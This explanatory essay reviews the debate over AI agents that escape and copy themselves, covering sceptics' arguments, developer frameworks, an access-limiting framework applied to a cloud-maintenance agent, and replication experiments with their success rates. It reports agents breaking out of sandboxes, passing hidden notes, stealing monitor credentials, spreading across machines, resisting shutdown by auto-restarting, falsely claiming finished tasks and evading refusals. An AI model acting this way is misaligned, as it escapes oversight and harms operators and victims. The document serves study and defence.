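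Scarce computing power is a good reason to doubt that escaped agents would outcompete everyone else, but a less convincing reason to think people could remove them. Criminal networks and insurgent groups survive for years against governments with far greater resources, often by dividing into cells that know little about each other. An agent could do the same with copies that share no accounts, hosting companies or methods. The copies might be difficult to eliminate even if they never controlled one chip in a thousand.

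A small population of agents that nobody can remove may still be only a nuisance, like existing botnets. To cause a catastrophe, it would need either more computing power than sceptics think it could get or access to something unusually dangerous.

Counting lawful systems as defenders is also a problem, because most of them are doing customer service or writing software, and somebody would have to redirect them. Some could become attackers themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were lawful systems until they left their sandbox, in the sense that OpenAI was running them deliberately. Agents inside a large developer can reach more computing power than any escaped copy is likely to have, so it is little reassurance about them that lawful systems outnumber escaped ones.

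### Criminals as the nearer danger

Watkins thinks that attention to escaped AI distracts from the more realistic near-term threat of criminals using agents to speed up attacks they already know how to carry out. He considers self-replication probably less urgent for now than ransomware, stolen credentials and the exploitation of known flaws, but also a warning about where those threats are heading. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School described Palisade's agent to Live Science as "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is a program that spreads by itself).

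Recent evidence supports the ranking. An article in Lawfare cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026. The evaluation found that the model was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with leading American models released only one to two months earlier, though it was weaker at finding and exploiting new flaws. Criminals can download such a model and use it immediately, without waiting for any AI system to act on its own.

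Yet a criminal could launch a spreading agent, so the two threats overlap. Air and colleagues put this possibility first in their list of threats. They describe self-spreading malware as routine and argue that AI would let it find flaws in unfamiliar systems and adapt to defenders. Someone who worries mainly about criminals therefore has a reason to study self-replication.

It is less clear whether criminals would want such a tool. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton University, argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology, that most cybercriminals are surprisingly low-tech and that their main difficulty is making money from an attack rather than carrying it out. An agent that can break into more computers does not solve that problem, and may make it worse if it spreads conspicuously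 and brings in the police before anyone has paid.

Governments care less about profit than criminals do, and may want to disrupt or spy on their rivals. Saxe's list of topics for ChinaTalk includes how states will train open-weight models further and turn them into "billion-dollar cyber weapons". A state could also buy the hardware that a criminal group would have to steal. The low-tech habits of ordinary criminals are therefore weak evidence about how the most capable attackers who might launch a spreading agent would behave.

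### Resilience instead of fear of escape

Narayanan and Kapoor have developed the most complete version of the sceptical position. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. They reject the view that AI is a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity. According to a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they conclude that society should rely mainly on resilience against catastrophic risk, and that drastic measures meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

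Resilience here means being able to absorb an attack and recover from it. A hospital that can restore its records from backups, and use paper records in the meantime, is better off whether the attacker was a criminal, a foreign government or a runaway agent. A large practical advantage of resilience is that people can start building it before they settle the argument about escape.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning in their essay on the 2026 incidents, which they call "primarily a security story". They want defences against each specific risk, starting with cyberattacks and extending to biological and military dangers. They think an extra dollar now does more good in control, which restricts an agent from outside the model, than in alignment, which changes the model so that it behaves better. Neither approach protects against malicious users who run their own models, and for that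 case Narayanan and Kapoor rely on stronger defences and resilience.

They do not claim, however, that ordinary security is already enough. They write that OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack with known control methods, but that thirty-year-old security techniques will not control increasingly capable agents. They say this will take research, usable tools and changes in how companies are run. They also consider it plausible that better agents will shift the advantage in cybersecurity to attackers.

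They write that their original essay paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular field such as cybersecurity. The admission about precautions weakens the wider sceptical case, because most of the objections in this debate describe what competent defenders can do, and so hold only where someone has done it.

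Narayanan and Kapoor still think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, the idea that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while it is still fairly harmless. The agents were far from causing serious harm and hid their traces poorly, and the public reacted fiercely. This is reasonable evidence, but known incidents will tend to involve agents that hide badly, because those that hide well are less likely to be detected.

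Some people who worry about loss of control also support resilience. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, regards loss of control as an urgent concern and says that existing work deals almost entirely with alignment and prevention. He proposes a framework for responding to catastrophic incidents, which he first sorts by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Preparation can reduce the cost of regaining control, but only where regaining it is possible. Resilience can therefore replace the fear of escape only if the sceptics are right that people will always be able to stop the agents.

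The other difficulty is that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. There they answer a critic who agrees with them about the economy but thinks that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify restrictions on what companies may release. They set out the drawbacks of such restrictions and propose ways to build resilience without them. A critic can fairly ask what happens if an agent spreads before governments fund these measures.

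### Why two developers dropped replication as a trigger

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a framework that names dangerous capabilities and describes the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Past versions of both frameworks listed autonomous replication, but the companies have since downgraded or removed it, which might suggest that they came to agree with the sceptics.

In 2025, the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved replication from the tracked categories, which can hold up a release, to a new list of research categories, which do not hold up releases. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that research categories could pose risks of severe harm but "do not yet meet our criteria to be Tracked Categories". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe,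 novel, and either immediate or irreversible to be tracked, while the research categories are areas that people understand poorly or cannot yet evaluate well. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company is investing in threat models and better ways to test for these capabilities.

OpenAI's stated reason is roughly that it can't yet specify or measure autonomous replication properly, not that ordinary security will contain a spreading agent. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a policy of defending only against dangers that can be specified in detail is "doomed", above all for autonomous replication. Palisade's experiments have since made the capability easier to measure, at least against undefended servers, so that part of OpenAI's reasoning is weaker than it was in 2025.

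OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may change again. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly date from 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version when the company announced on 1 September that its model Astra had reached the highest level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI also maintains a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the EU code of practice, which covers loss of control whether or not the Preparedness Framework tracks it.

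Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy treated autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. Version 2.0, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3, and version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. Air and colleagues, who trace these changes, do not say why Anthropic made them. The last change may have little practical effect. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that ASL-3 protections should continue to apply to all of Anthropic's models, in which case a trigger for them adds little. He also reads the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, "not a set of commitments".

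Anthropic has since amended the policy. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, but none for replication. The report also argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe when customers use them than when the company uses them internally. Two months later, Anthropic's researchers predicted that self-replicating agents would eventually run on hardware outside human control, so the lack of a new replication threshold does not mean that the company expects to contain them.

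## The case for deciding what agents may touch

Nobody can yet reliably measure what a model could or would do, and OpenAI's difficulty in specifying and measuring replication is one example. People who hold the third position therefore want to control the risk by limiting where an agent runs and what it can reach, which its operator decides. They don't have to settle whether the sceptics are right, because an agent with little access can do little harm on either view, as long as the limits hold.

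After the incidents of summer 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* argued that a model's access and permissions now matter more for security than its intelligence. A test by the UK AI Security Institute supports this. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, reports that the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. The test setup let the agents do more than the testers intended, so they did not have to escape the sandbox. A setup that allowed less could have prevented these actions, whatever the models' abilities or tendencies.

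### Why not start with the model

Stix and colleagues say that limits based on capabilities and propensities would be ideal, but they think nobody can use such limits yet. Researchers disagree about which capabilities an AI system needs to cause loss of control, and about what those capabilities consist of. For instance, some think an agent would have to copy itself, and others do not.

No one knows how much of a capability is too much, either. In 2025, Anthropic set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind set one at a substantial acceleration of AI development. Neither threshold measures how close a model is to causing loss of control. Capabilities can also combine. A model that is only fairly good at persuasion and hacking might be judged safe when tested on each separately, yet still be able to persuade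 an employee to reveal a password and then use it effectively.

Testing has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

Looking at access instead reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In their checklist, Stix and colleagues tell operators to consider what behaviour each form of access would unlock "given the AI system capabilities", and whether the system could manipulate its users into granting it more access. An operator who cannot answer these questions has to assume the agent is very capable, and will then probably refuse some access that would have been safe.

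### The framework applied to a cloud agent

Stix and colleagues propose that operators examine an agent's deployment context, affordances and permissions. Their example is an email assistant. An agent that maintains cloud servers is a harder case, because its job includes creating new servers, which a spreading agent also needs to do.

An online furniture shop with 40 web servers might want an agent to install security updates, restart crashed programs, and add as many as ten servers when traffic rises. The quickest way to set this up would be to give the agent the administrator's credential for the shop's whole cloud account. That credential also gives access to the customer database, the backups and a few servers with AI chips.

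**Deployment context** is what the agent is for and where it runs. A system that transcribes old documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps the same army choose targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there could do severe harm and spread before anyone had time to step in. Their examples are critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They would refuse a few deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

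A furniture shop is not high-stakes, but Stix and colleagues want every operator to check whether a failure could spread to other systems. In this shop it could, because one mistaken clean-up might delete both the database and the backups needed to restore it. A faulty update installed everywhere at once would take down the whole shop. So the firm moves the database, the backups and the AI chips to a separate account that the agent's credential can't access, and it has the agent update a few servers at a time.

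For each **affordance**, Stix and colleagues ask whether the task requires it and what else it would make possible. The administrator's credential and the usual office setup would give this agent seven affordances: the control panel for servers, a command line on each server, credential management, billing, email, the open internet, and the ticket system in which staff log problems. Stix and colleagues single out credential management and the creation of cloud accounts because an agent with that access can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. The task doesn't require credential management, cloud account creation, billing, or email. The agent has to download updates, but it can get them from an internal store of approved software instead of the open internet.

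One weakness of the checklist is that it goes through affordances one at a time. An office assistant's mailbox and phone could each pass such a review, even though together they let the assistant reset most of its user's passwords. Stix and colleagues list compounding risks among their open questions. Removing affordances makes this problem more manageable because it leaves fewer combinations to check. Going from seven affordances to four reduces the number of combinations of two or more from 120 to 11.

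Stix and colleagues recommend limiting the **permissions** for the remaining affordances to the minimum the task requires, which is the rule of least privilege. They also want operators to weigh each permission against the resulting loss of oversight. The agent can perform restarts without approval, because a needless restart does little damage and the agent would be of little use if someone had to approve every restart at three in the morning. Deleting a disk can be permanent, so the agent has to open a ticket and leave the deletion to a person. Permission to run any command would reduce oversight the most, because the agent could act without anyone knowing what it ran, so the firm gives it a fixed list of maintenance commands.

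| Step | What the agent keeps | What the firm removes |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | The 40 web servers | The database, the backups and the AI chips |
| Affordances | Control panel, command line, store of approved updates, ticket system | Credential management, billing, email, the open internet |
| Permissions | Restarting programs, installing approved updates, adding up to ten ordinary servers | Deleting disks, changing firewall rules, turning off logs, running any other command |

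The agent now lacks most of what it would need to spread. The ten extra servers have no AI chips, so they are poor hosts for a large model. A 50-kilobyte harness would fit on any of them, but the agent has no permitted way to install one or connect it to a model. These limits hold only if the cloud provider's controls enforce them.

Stix and colleagues' email example leaves out attackers who hijack an assistant with instructions hidden in a message. Someone could do the same to the shop's agent by planting text in an error log it reads. The limits help here too, because they apply no matter who instructs the agent. Stix and colleagues advise operators to repeat the review at regular intervals and whenever the risk changes, for instance when a more capable model replaces the old one.

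Bengio and colleagues use a similar set of three factors in the *International AI Safety Report*: the criticality of the setting, the agent's access and its permissions. Charlotte Stix was also in that report's writing group, so it is not independent support for the framework. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) also wrote a loss-of-control framework for the people responsible for operating AI systems.

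### Access that an agent takes

An operator decides what access to give an agent, but the agent may take more. Infosecurity Magazine distinguishes two kinds of failure in the summer's incidents. Anthropic's models reached outside systems through a misconfigured test environment and then used ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords. A careful review of their access could have caught that. OpenAI's model reportedly found and exploited a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI had already decided that its agents should stay inside their sandboxes, so a better decision about access would not have been enough.

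It is also hard to list everything an affordance makes possible. According to The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, OpenAI's agents discovered they could leave notes for each other on an internal package server, which supplies software to other machines. Few reviewers would have thought of a package server as a way to send messages. The furniture shop's agent has access to a similar store of software, so the firm should let the agent read from it but not write to it.

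The framework offers much less protection against someone who launches a spreading agent on purpose, because that person is the operator and does not want to limit it. Potential victims can still restrict what programs may do on their own machines, but this is ordinary security and works only as well as each victim maintains it.

### Ruling out full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Hugging Face, take a stronger position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, the model does not affect what the program does next, and at the highest, it writes and runs its own code. They argue that the risks to people increase with the control handed over, and that developers should not build systems at the highest level.

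A good argument for this position is that once an agent can write and run any code, nobody can check its possible actions against a short list. The furniture shop applied the same reasoning to a single agent when it refused to let the agent run arbitrary commands.

But autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger. An agent that writes its own code inside a sealed sandbox may be safer than a much simpler program with administrator credentials. A ban would also require agreement among developers, and many of their customers already use agents that write and run code. A firm can restrict its own agents' access without such agreement. Supporters of a ban can reply that firms may later loosen these restrictions, a risk that doesn't arise if the system is never built.

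### Pressure to widen access

Stix and colleagues share this worry about their own framework. Limits make an agent less useful, and this loss grows as models improve. The researchers expect economic gain and strategic competition to push firms and governments into granting wider access, even in high-stakes settings. The New Indian Express similarly argues that developers raised their capital on the promise of artificial general intelligence, so any developer that does not keep scaling up looks imprudent.

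Access can widen without any such rivalry. Suppose the furniture shop goes offline one night, and the agent reports that it could fix the fault by changing one firewall rule. The engineer on duty grants the permission and forgets to withdraw it. Each grant is reasonable at the time, but after a dozen nights like this, the agent has regained much of the access that the firm took away.

Stix and colleagues expect this process to end in what they call a "state of vulnerability". In this state, a sufficiently capable AI system has enough resources, affordances and permissions to cause loss of control, or could get them by itself, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger would be a malfunction, either misalignment or a "pure malfunction" unrelated to the system's goals. Their example of a pure malfunction is an old language model that explained the word "distribute" when asked about an unrelated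 and very rare string of letters.

They think a society in this state is highly unlikely to avoid loss of control indefinitely, since even a perfectly aligned system would malfunction occasionally. They see every change in the model, its task or its access as another chance of losing control.

The argument depends heavily on the word "indefinitely." If the risk stayed at 1% a year, the chance of at least one such event would be 39% over 50 years and 87% over 200. If the risk started at 1% but better safeguards halved it every decade, the total chance would never exceed about 18%. Loss of control therefore becomes nearly certain only if the annual risk does not keep falling fast enough, which Stix and colleagues do not show.

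They also argue that people should assume loss of control will eventually happen, because nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction. That assumption may be sensible for planning, but it is not evidence of what will happen. Most malfunctions are harmless, such as explaining a word wrongly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a related point about AI capabilities growing faster than people's means of control. A widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they need to be.

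Stix and colleagues' advice is useful even if they are too pessimistic. They want society to avoid the state of vulnerability if it can, and otherwise to keep the danger suspended through threat modelling, emergency plans, testing, controls and close monitoring.

### Noticing when the limits fail

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, sees monitoring as the main weakness. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the institute in December, Verma (2026) argues that AI developers moved quickly to tighten restrictions after the summer, but that the ability to detect loss of control, which people need in order to contain or control AI, has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

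OpenAI's experience supports her. The New Indian Express reports that agents in a training run gained internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six, and that people noticed them only when the agents crashed a server. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

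Limits can still reduce the damage an agent does before anyone notices. Suppose the shop's agent misuses its servers for eight days undetected. If it is capped at ten extra servers, at 20 cents an hour each, they would cost the shop $384. With the administrator's credential, the agent could have rented 100 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $48,000 to $77,000 over the same period at the rental prices Palisade Research's team gives. A cap on servers does nothing about harm that takes only a minute, such as copying the customer database. The shop prevents that by giving the agent no access to the database.

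Narrow permissions also make an agent's misbehavior easier to detect. An agent with an administrator's credential can do almost anything in the account without appearing to exceed its authority. If it is permitted only a dozen actions, an attempt at any other can raise an alarm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Something Mysterious Is Happening* defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system has diverged from "authorized constraints" so far that its operator can no longer prevent or limit unwanted outcomes, or return it to a safe state. People can spot a divergence before it goes that far only if someone has already set the constraints.

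US government guidance combines the two approaches. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the standards agency wrote with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends technical controls and monitoring for unexpected activity. A separate practice covers securing the monitors themselves. OpenAI's agents obtained the credentials for a security monitoring tool, according to The New Indian Express. To protect its own monitoring, the furniture shop should send its logs to an account that the agent cannot open.

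Some warning signs appear only when incidents from many firms are compared. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a five-level scale, whose third level is several incidents with the same pattern in different deployments or uses. The furniture shop's logs might contain one of these incidents, but the shop could not recognise the pattern unless other firms reported theirs. NIST recommends that organisations coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly, but all of its practices are voluntary. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

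## Can agents copy themselves onto other machines?

The dispute over containment depends partly on whether an agent can set up a working copy of itself on a machine it was never meant to use. Several research groups have tested this since 2025, and by the summer of 2026 two had seen agents break into machines and copy themselves there. But all the agents had help. Depending on the test, researchers supplied a login, the address of a vulnerable machine, suitable chips or ready-made copying tools. The success rates mean little unless the reader knows what help was given.

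### Testing the parts separately

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) separately tests the abilities an agent would need to copy itself. Its designers worked backwards from a successful replication until they reached abilities small enough to test. The benchmark has 20 families of tasks in the four domains described earlier. In one task, the agent opens an account with a cloud provider and handles simulated confirmation codes. In another, it builds software for controlling a network of machines. All the tasks run in a sandbox, mostly with imitations of the outside services.

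The institute tried seven models. The best, which Air and colleagues identify as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of 20 in their hardest versions. These are "pass@10" scores, meaning the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, and this is a generous measure. If attempts are independent and equally difficult, a model reaches 50% when it succeeds in only about 7% of single attempts:

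1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.50.

An agent loses little by failing nine times to copy itself if it can retry unnoticed, but it may not get a tenth attempt if each one sets off an alarm or costs money.

The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed an identity check that required a selfie and a matching fake identity card, and some drew the card out of simple shapes. The institute expected better image generation to make this check much easier to pass. The models also struggled to set up agents that would keep running and to get model weights past realistic security.

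The institute concludes that a model that can't do one of the parts probably can't replicate. It doesn't conclude that a model that can do them all will succeed, because the model may still fail to put them together. Some models' scores may also be too low, because a few reported finishing tasks they had not started, and others refused to continue once they identified the environment as simulated.

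According to Air and colleagues, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 shows scores on self-replication tests rising from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. If the 60% is an average over separate tasks, as in RepliBench, the chance of an agent producing a complete copy could be much lower. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four only 13% of the time.

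### Copying with the access supplied

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process from start to finish. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) count a replication as successful only if the copy is running, can do what the original does, and would keep running if the original were shut down.

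This definition limits which models can be tested. A language model normally cannot read its own weights, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains, but an agent may be able to copy the weights file if it has access to it. Pan and colleagues therefore chose 32 models, mainly open-weight ones, and gave each the same harness.

Each model made ten attempts. The agent ran in one container, a closed-off environment that behaves like a separate computer, and had to set up its copy in another container on the same physical server. In the prompt, the researchers told the agent to replicate itself and gave it the key it needed to request the second container, which came with a data-centre chip and basic software, but they did not explain how to make the copy. They also left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the agent had to work out what was missing. An attempt succeeded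 if the model and the harness were both running in the second container and the copy answered a greeting. Smaller models had 40 minutes and larger ones had two hours.

Eleven of the 32 models copied themselves at least once in ten attempts. Two of them, Qwen2.5-32B and a version of Mistral Large, succeeded seven times. A Qwen model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough for a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, since seven successes are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%. The count of eleven is also more likely to be too low than too high, because a model that succeeds one time in ten on average will still fail all ten attempts in 35% of cases.

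Pan and colleagues contrast their results with earlier tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in which the companies' models could complete few of the steps. They think the companies got less out of their models than they could have. Pan and colleagues' own harness made the model list what it still lacked at each step and plan three steps ahead. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because the companies did not publish enough detail about their harnesses.

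The team then made the task harder for one model, Qwen2.5-72B. It still copied itself to machines with missing software, blocked network ports or too little disk space, and it sometimes deleted files on the target to make room. In a single run in which the researchers told it to prevent anyone from ending its program, it set the program to restart automatically. Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, the project's web page, also reports that a copy made another copy when asked, but gives no success rate.

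The researchers gave the agents the credential they needed, so the study leaves out the difficult part for an agent that has to break in. But some agents already have such a credential for their work. If the furniture shop had given its agent the administrator's credential, the agent could have requested a new server much as these agents did. The Fudan study shows that even an agent running on a fairly small model can copy itself if it already has access to another machine.

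The student-led benchmark *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, September 2025) is less informative than its name suggests. It gave eight models five tasks each, and they passed 26 of the 40. The easiest task was to duplicate a file in the same folder, and the hardest was to copy the agent's code into a neighbouring container, without having to run it there. Each container had one gigabyte of disk space, far too little for a large model's weights. The overall score is harder still to interpret, because it rewards speed and economy as well as success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed two tasks, tied for first with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed all five.

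### Palisade's study: breaking in first

Palisade Research tested the break-in and the copying together in a May 2026 study, which drew many objections from security specialists. Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments in which an agent started on one machine and had to leave a working copy of a model on another. The target machine had one planted weakness and no defences.

The researchers tracked eight milestones. The first four cover the break-in: finding the vulnerable program, obtaining a login, using it, and gaining administrator rights. The other four cover the copying: finding the model's files, transferring the weights, starting the model on the new machine, and getting it to answer a request. A run counted as a success if it reached the eighth milestone, whether or not the copy could do anything further.

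The researchers named the target and made sure it had the right chips and enough disk space, and nobody had to approve the agents' commands. But the agents had to find the weakness themselves and decide how to exploit it, transfer the files and get the model running. The open-weight models worked in pairs, in which one agent broke in and a second did the copying, because a single agent tended to reach the limit on how much text it could handle.

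| Model | Copies that answered | Success rate without refusals | With refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
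| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues exclude refusals from the rates they report, which suits a study of what models can do. Someone who wants to launch a spreading agent can rephrase the request until the model agrees, and the Qwen models' refusals were inconsistent and easy to get around. The last column gives a better idea of what happens when someone asks only once. The two measures differ most for GPT-5.4, which refused 46 of 82 requests, and for Qwen3.5-122B.

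In the 81% of runs where Opus 4.6 succeeded, the model it left running on the new machine was Qwen3.5-122B rather than Opus. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so the researchers put Qwen's files on the starting machine and had the agents copy those. Qwen managed the same task in only 19% of its own runs, so an Opus agent that spread this way would leave behind copies much less capable of continuing than it was. Only the Qwen models copied their own weights. Air and colleagues use the closed models to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up.

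For some models, getting the copy to run was harder than breaking in. Opus 4.5 gained administrator rights in all 37 of its runs but produced a copy that responded in only six. Opus 4.6 was no better at breaking in, and almost all of its improvement over Opus 4.5 came from getting the copied model to run. Qwen3.5-122B gained administrator rights in 30 of 47 runs, but its second agent started in only half of those. Later steps usually failed because the agent filled its context window or the transfer took too long. The researchers had not tuned their harness for the task, and a better one could probably prevent many of these failures.

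This order of difficulty might not hold outside the laboratory, where the weakness would be harder to find and defences might be running. The success rates are also imprecise because the number of runs was modest. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B both succeeded in 33% of runs, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4 and from 22% to 47% for Qwen3.6-27B. The increase from 2 successes in 36 runs for Opus 4 to 29 in 36 for Opus 4.6 is too large to be chance.

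Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and set up a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to a machine in India. Each break-in exploited a different weakness. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment.

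Each machine already had the next target's address, so the copies didn't have to search for targets. The researchers report only one run of this kind, which shows that a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed. If Qwen3.6-27B succeeded at each of the three steps as often as it did in the main tests, it would complete one chain in 27.

### How often a chain would continue

For the larger Qwen3.5-122B, Air and colleagues measured each step of a chain separately. Its success rates were 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If the steps are independent, the chance that one attempt at each gets all the way through is

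9/47 × 10/114 × 6/94 ≈ 0.0011,

or roughly 1 in 1,000. This sounds reassuring, but the figure is very rough, and it answers a narrower question than whether the agent would spread.

One problem is that each step had only six to ten successes. If all three true rates were at the low end of their 95% ranges, the result would be about 1 in 6,700, and if all were at the high end, it would be about 1 in 150. All three are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction, so the real uncertainty is somewhat smaller, but still large.

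The second and third steps also began from saved versions of machines that earlier agents had set up successfully. Multiplying the rates makes sense only if those saved machines were typical. An oddity in one of them, such as an awkward file layout, could have affected every run that started from it. The targets also differed, and the third may have been harder, so the fall from 19% to 6% doesn't show that copies get worse with each generation.

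The most important assumption is that each copy gets one attempt. A real copy could try again or try another machine. The table shows how much extra attempts change the result, assuming attempts are independent and there are enough weak machines.

| Step | Success rate without refusals | With refusals counted as failures | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
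| First | 19% | 7% | 88% |
| Second | 9% | 9% | 60% |
| Third | 6% | 1.4% | 48% |
| All three | about 1 in 930 | about 1 in 11,000 | about 1 in 4 |

With ten attempts at each step, the chance of completing the chain rises from 1 in 930 to about 1 in 4. At a 6% success rate per attempt, a copy would need about 16 attempts to produce one new copy on average (an R of 1). If each attempt took an hour, the copy would have to survive for 16 hours and find 16 suitable machines. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, three attempts would be enough.

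The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* notes that Palisade also published a simulator of how such agents might spread. The simulator assumes the agents would be as effective in the real world as in the tests, which the security specialists doubt.

### A week on a network of weak machines

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* a month after Palisade's study. They released a spreading agent on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, office computers and connected devices. The agent used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre chip. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening, and copies could keep retrying throughout each run.

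On average, the agent gained administrator rights on 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and set up copies on 20.4 of them (61.8% of the network). The copies made further copies, for an average of 5.1 generations and a maximum of seven. The agent and its copies took about five days to reach half the network. Growth was roughly linear at first, at around three machines a day, and then slowed as the easy targets ran out. The number of copies did not appear to double at regular intervals, although a network this small leaves little room for that.

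These agents had more help than Palisade's. Guan and colleagues built the harness for this purpose, with ready-made tools for copying, a library of advice on attacks, and a way for copies to share passwords and divide up the targets. They found the copying tools necessary because the model kept making mistakes when it tried to install software by itself. With the tools, it succeeded in 88% of the cases where it had broken in. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could be reached from the others, and none ran antivirus software, an active firewall or intrusion detection software.

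In these runs, a single break-in attempt succeeded 44% of the time, but copies had broken into about 70% of the machines by the end of the week because they kept retrying where others had failed. If attempts were independent, ten of them would succeed on 99.7% of machines. Yet on average, about ten of the 33 machines had still not been broken into, even though each had a known weakness and no defences. Because the copies run the same model, a problem that stops one will often stop the next. The ten-attempt column in the table above therefore probably overstates the agent's chances when it has to return to the same machine.

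Three additional machines had weaknesses that became public only after the model's training. The agent could look up published information about them, and it gained administrator rights in 41 of 67 attempts. Fixing only the flaws a model learned about in training would therefore not be enough. The agent also changed its own code several times after failed attempts. The researchers had expected that the agent might take control of anything inside the virtual machines, so they enforced the experiment's limits from outside.

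Guan and colleagues emphasise that their worm doesn't need a commercial AI service, which could cut it off. The week-long runs did not test this, because the researchers saved chips by running the model for every copy on a shared pool of their own. Switching off that pool would have stopped every copy. In separate trials with chips attached to the target machines, the agent installed the model, started it and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts. This is good evidence that the copies could have run the model without the shared pool, though the worm would probably have spread more slowly. The researchers acknowledge that their timings may be optimistic for an attacker who starts with a single chip.

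### What nobody has shown yet

These experiments leave three large gaps: defended networks, agents that pay their own way, and copies that last for weeks.

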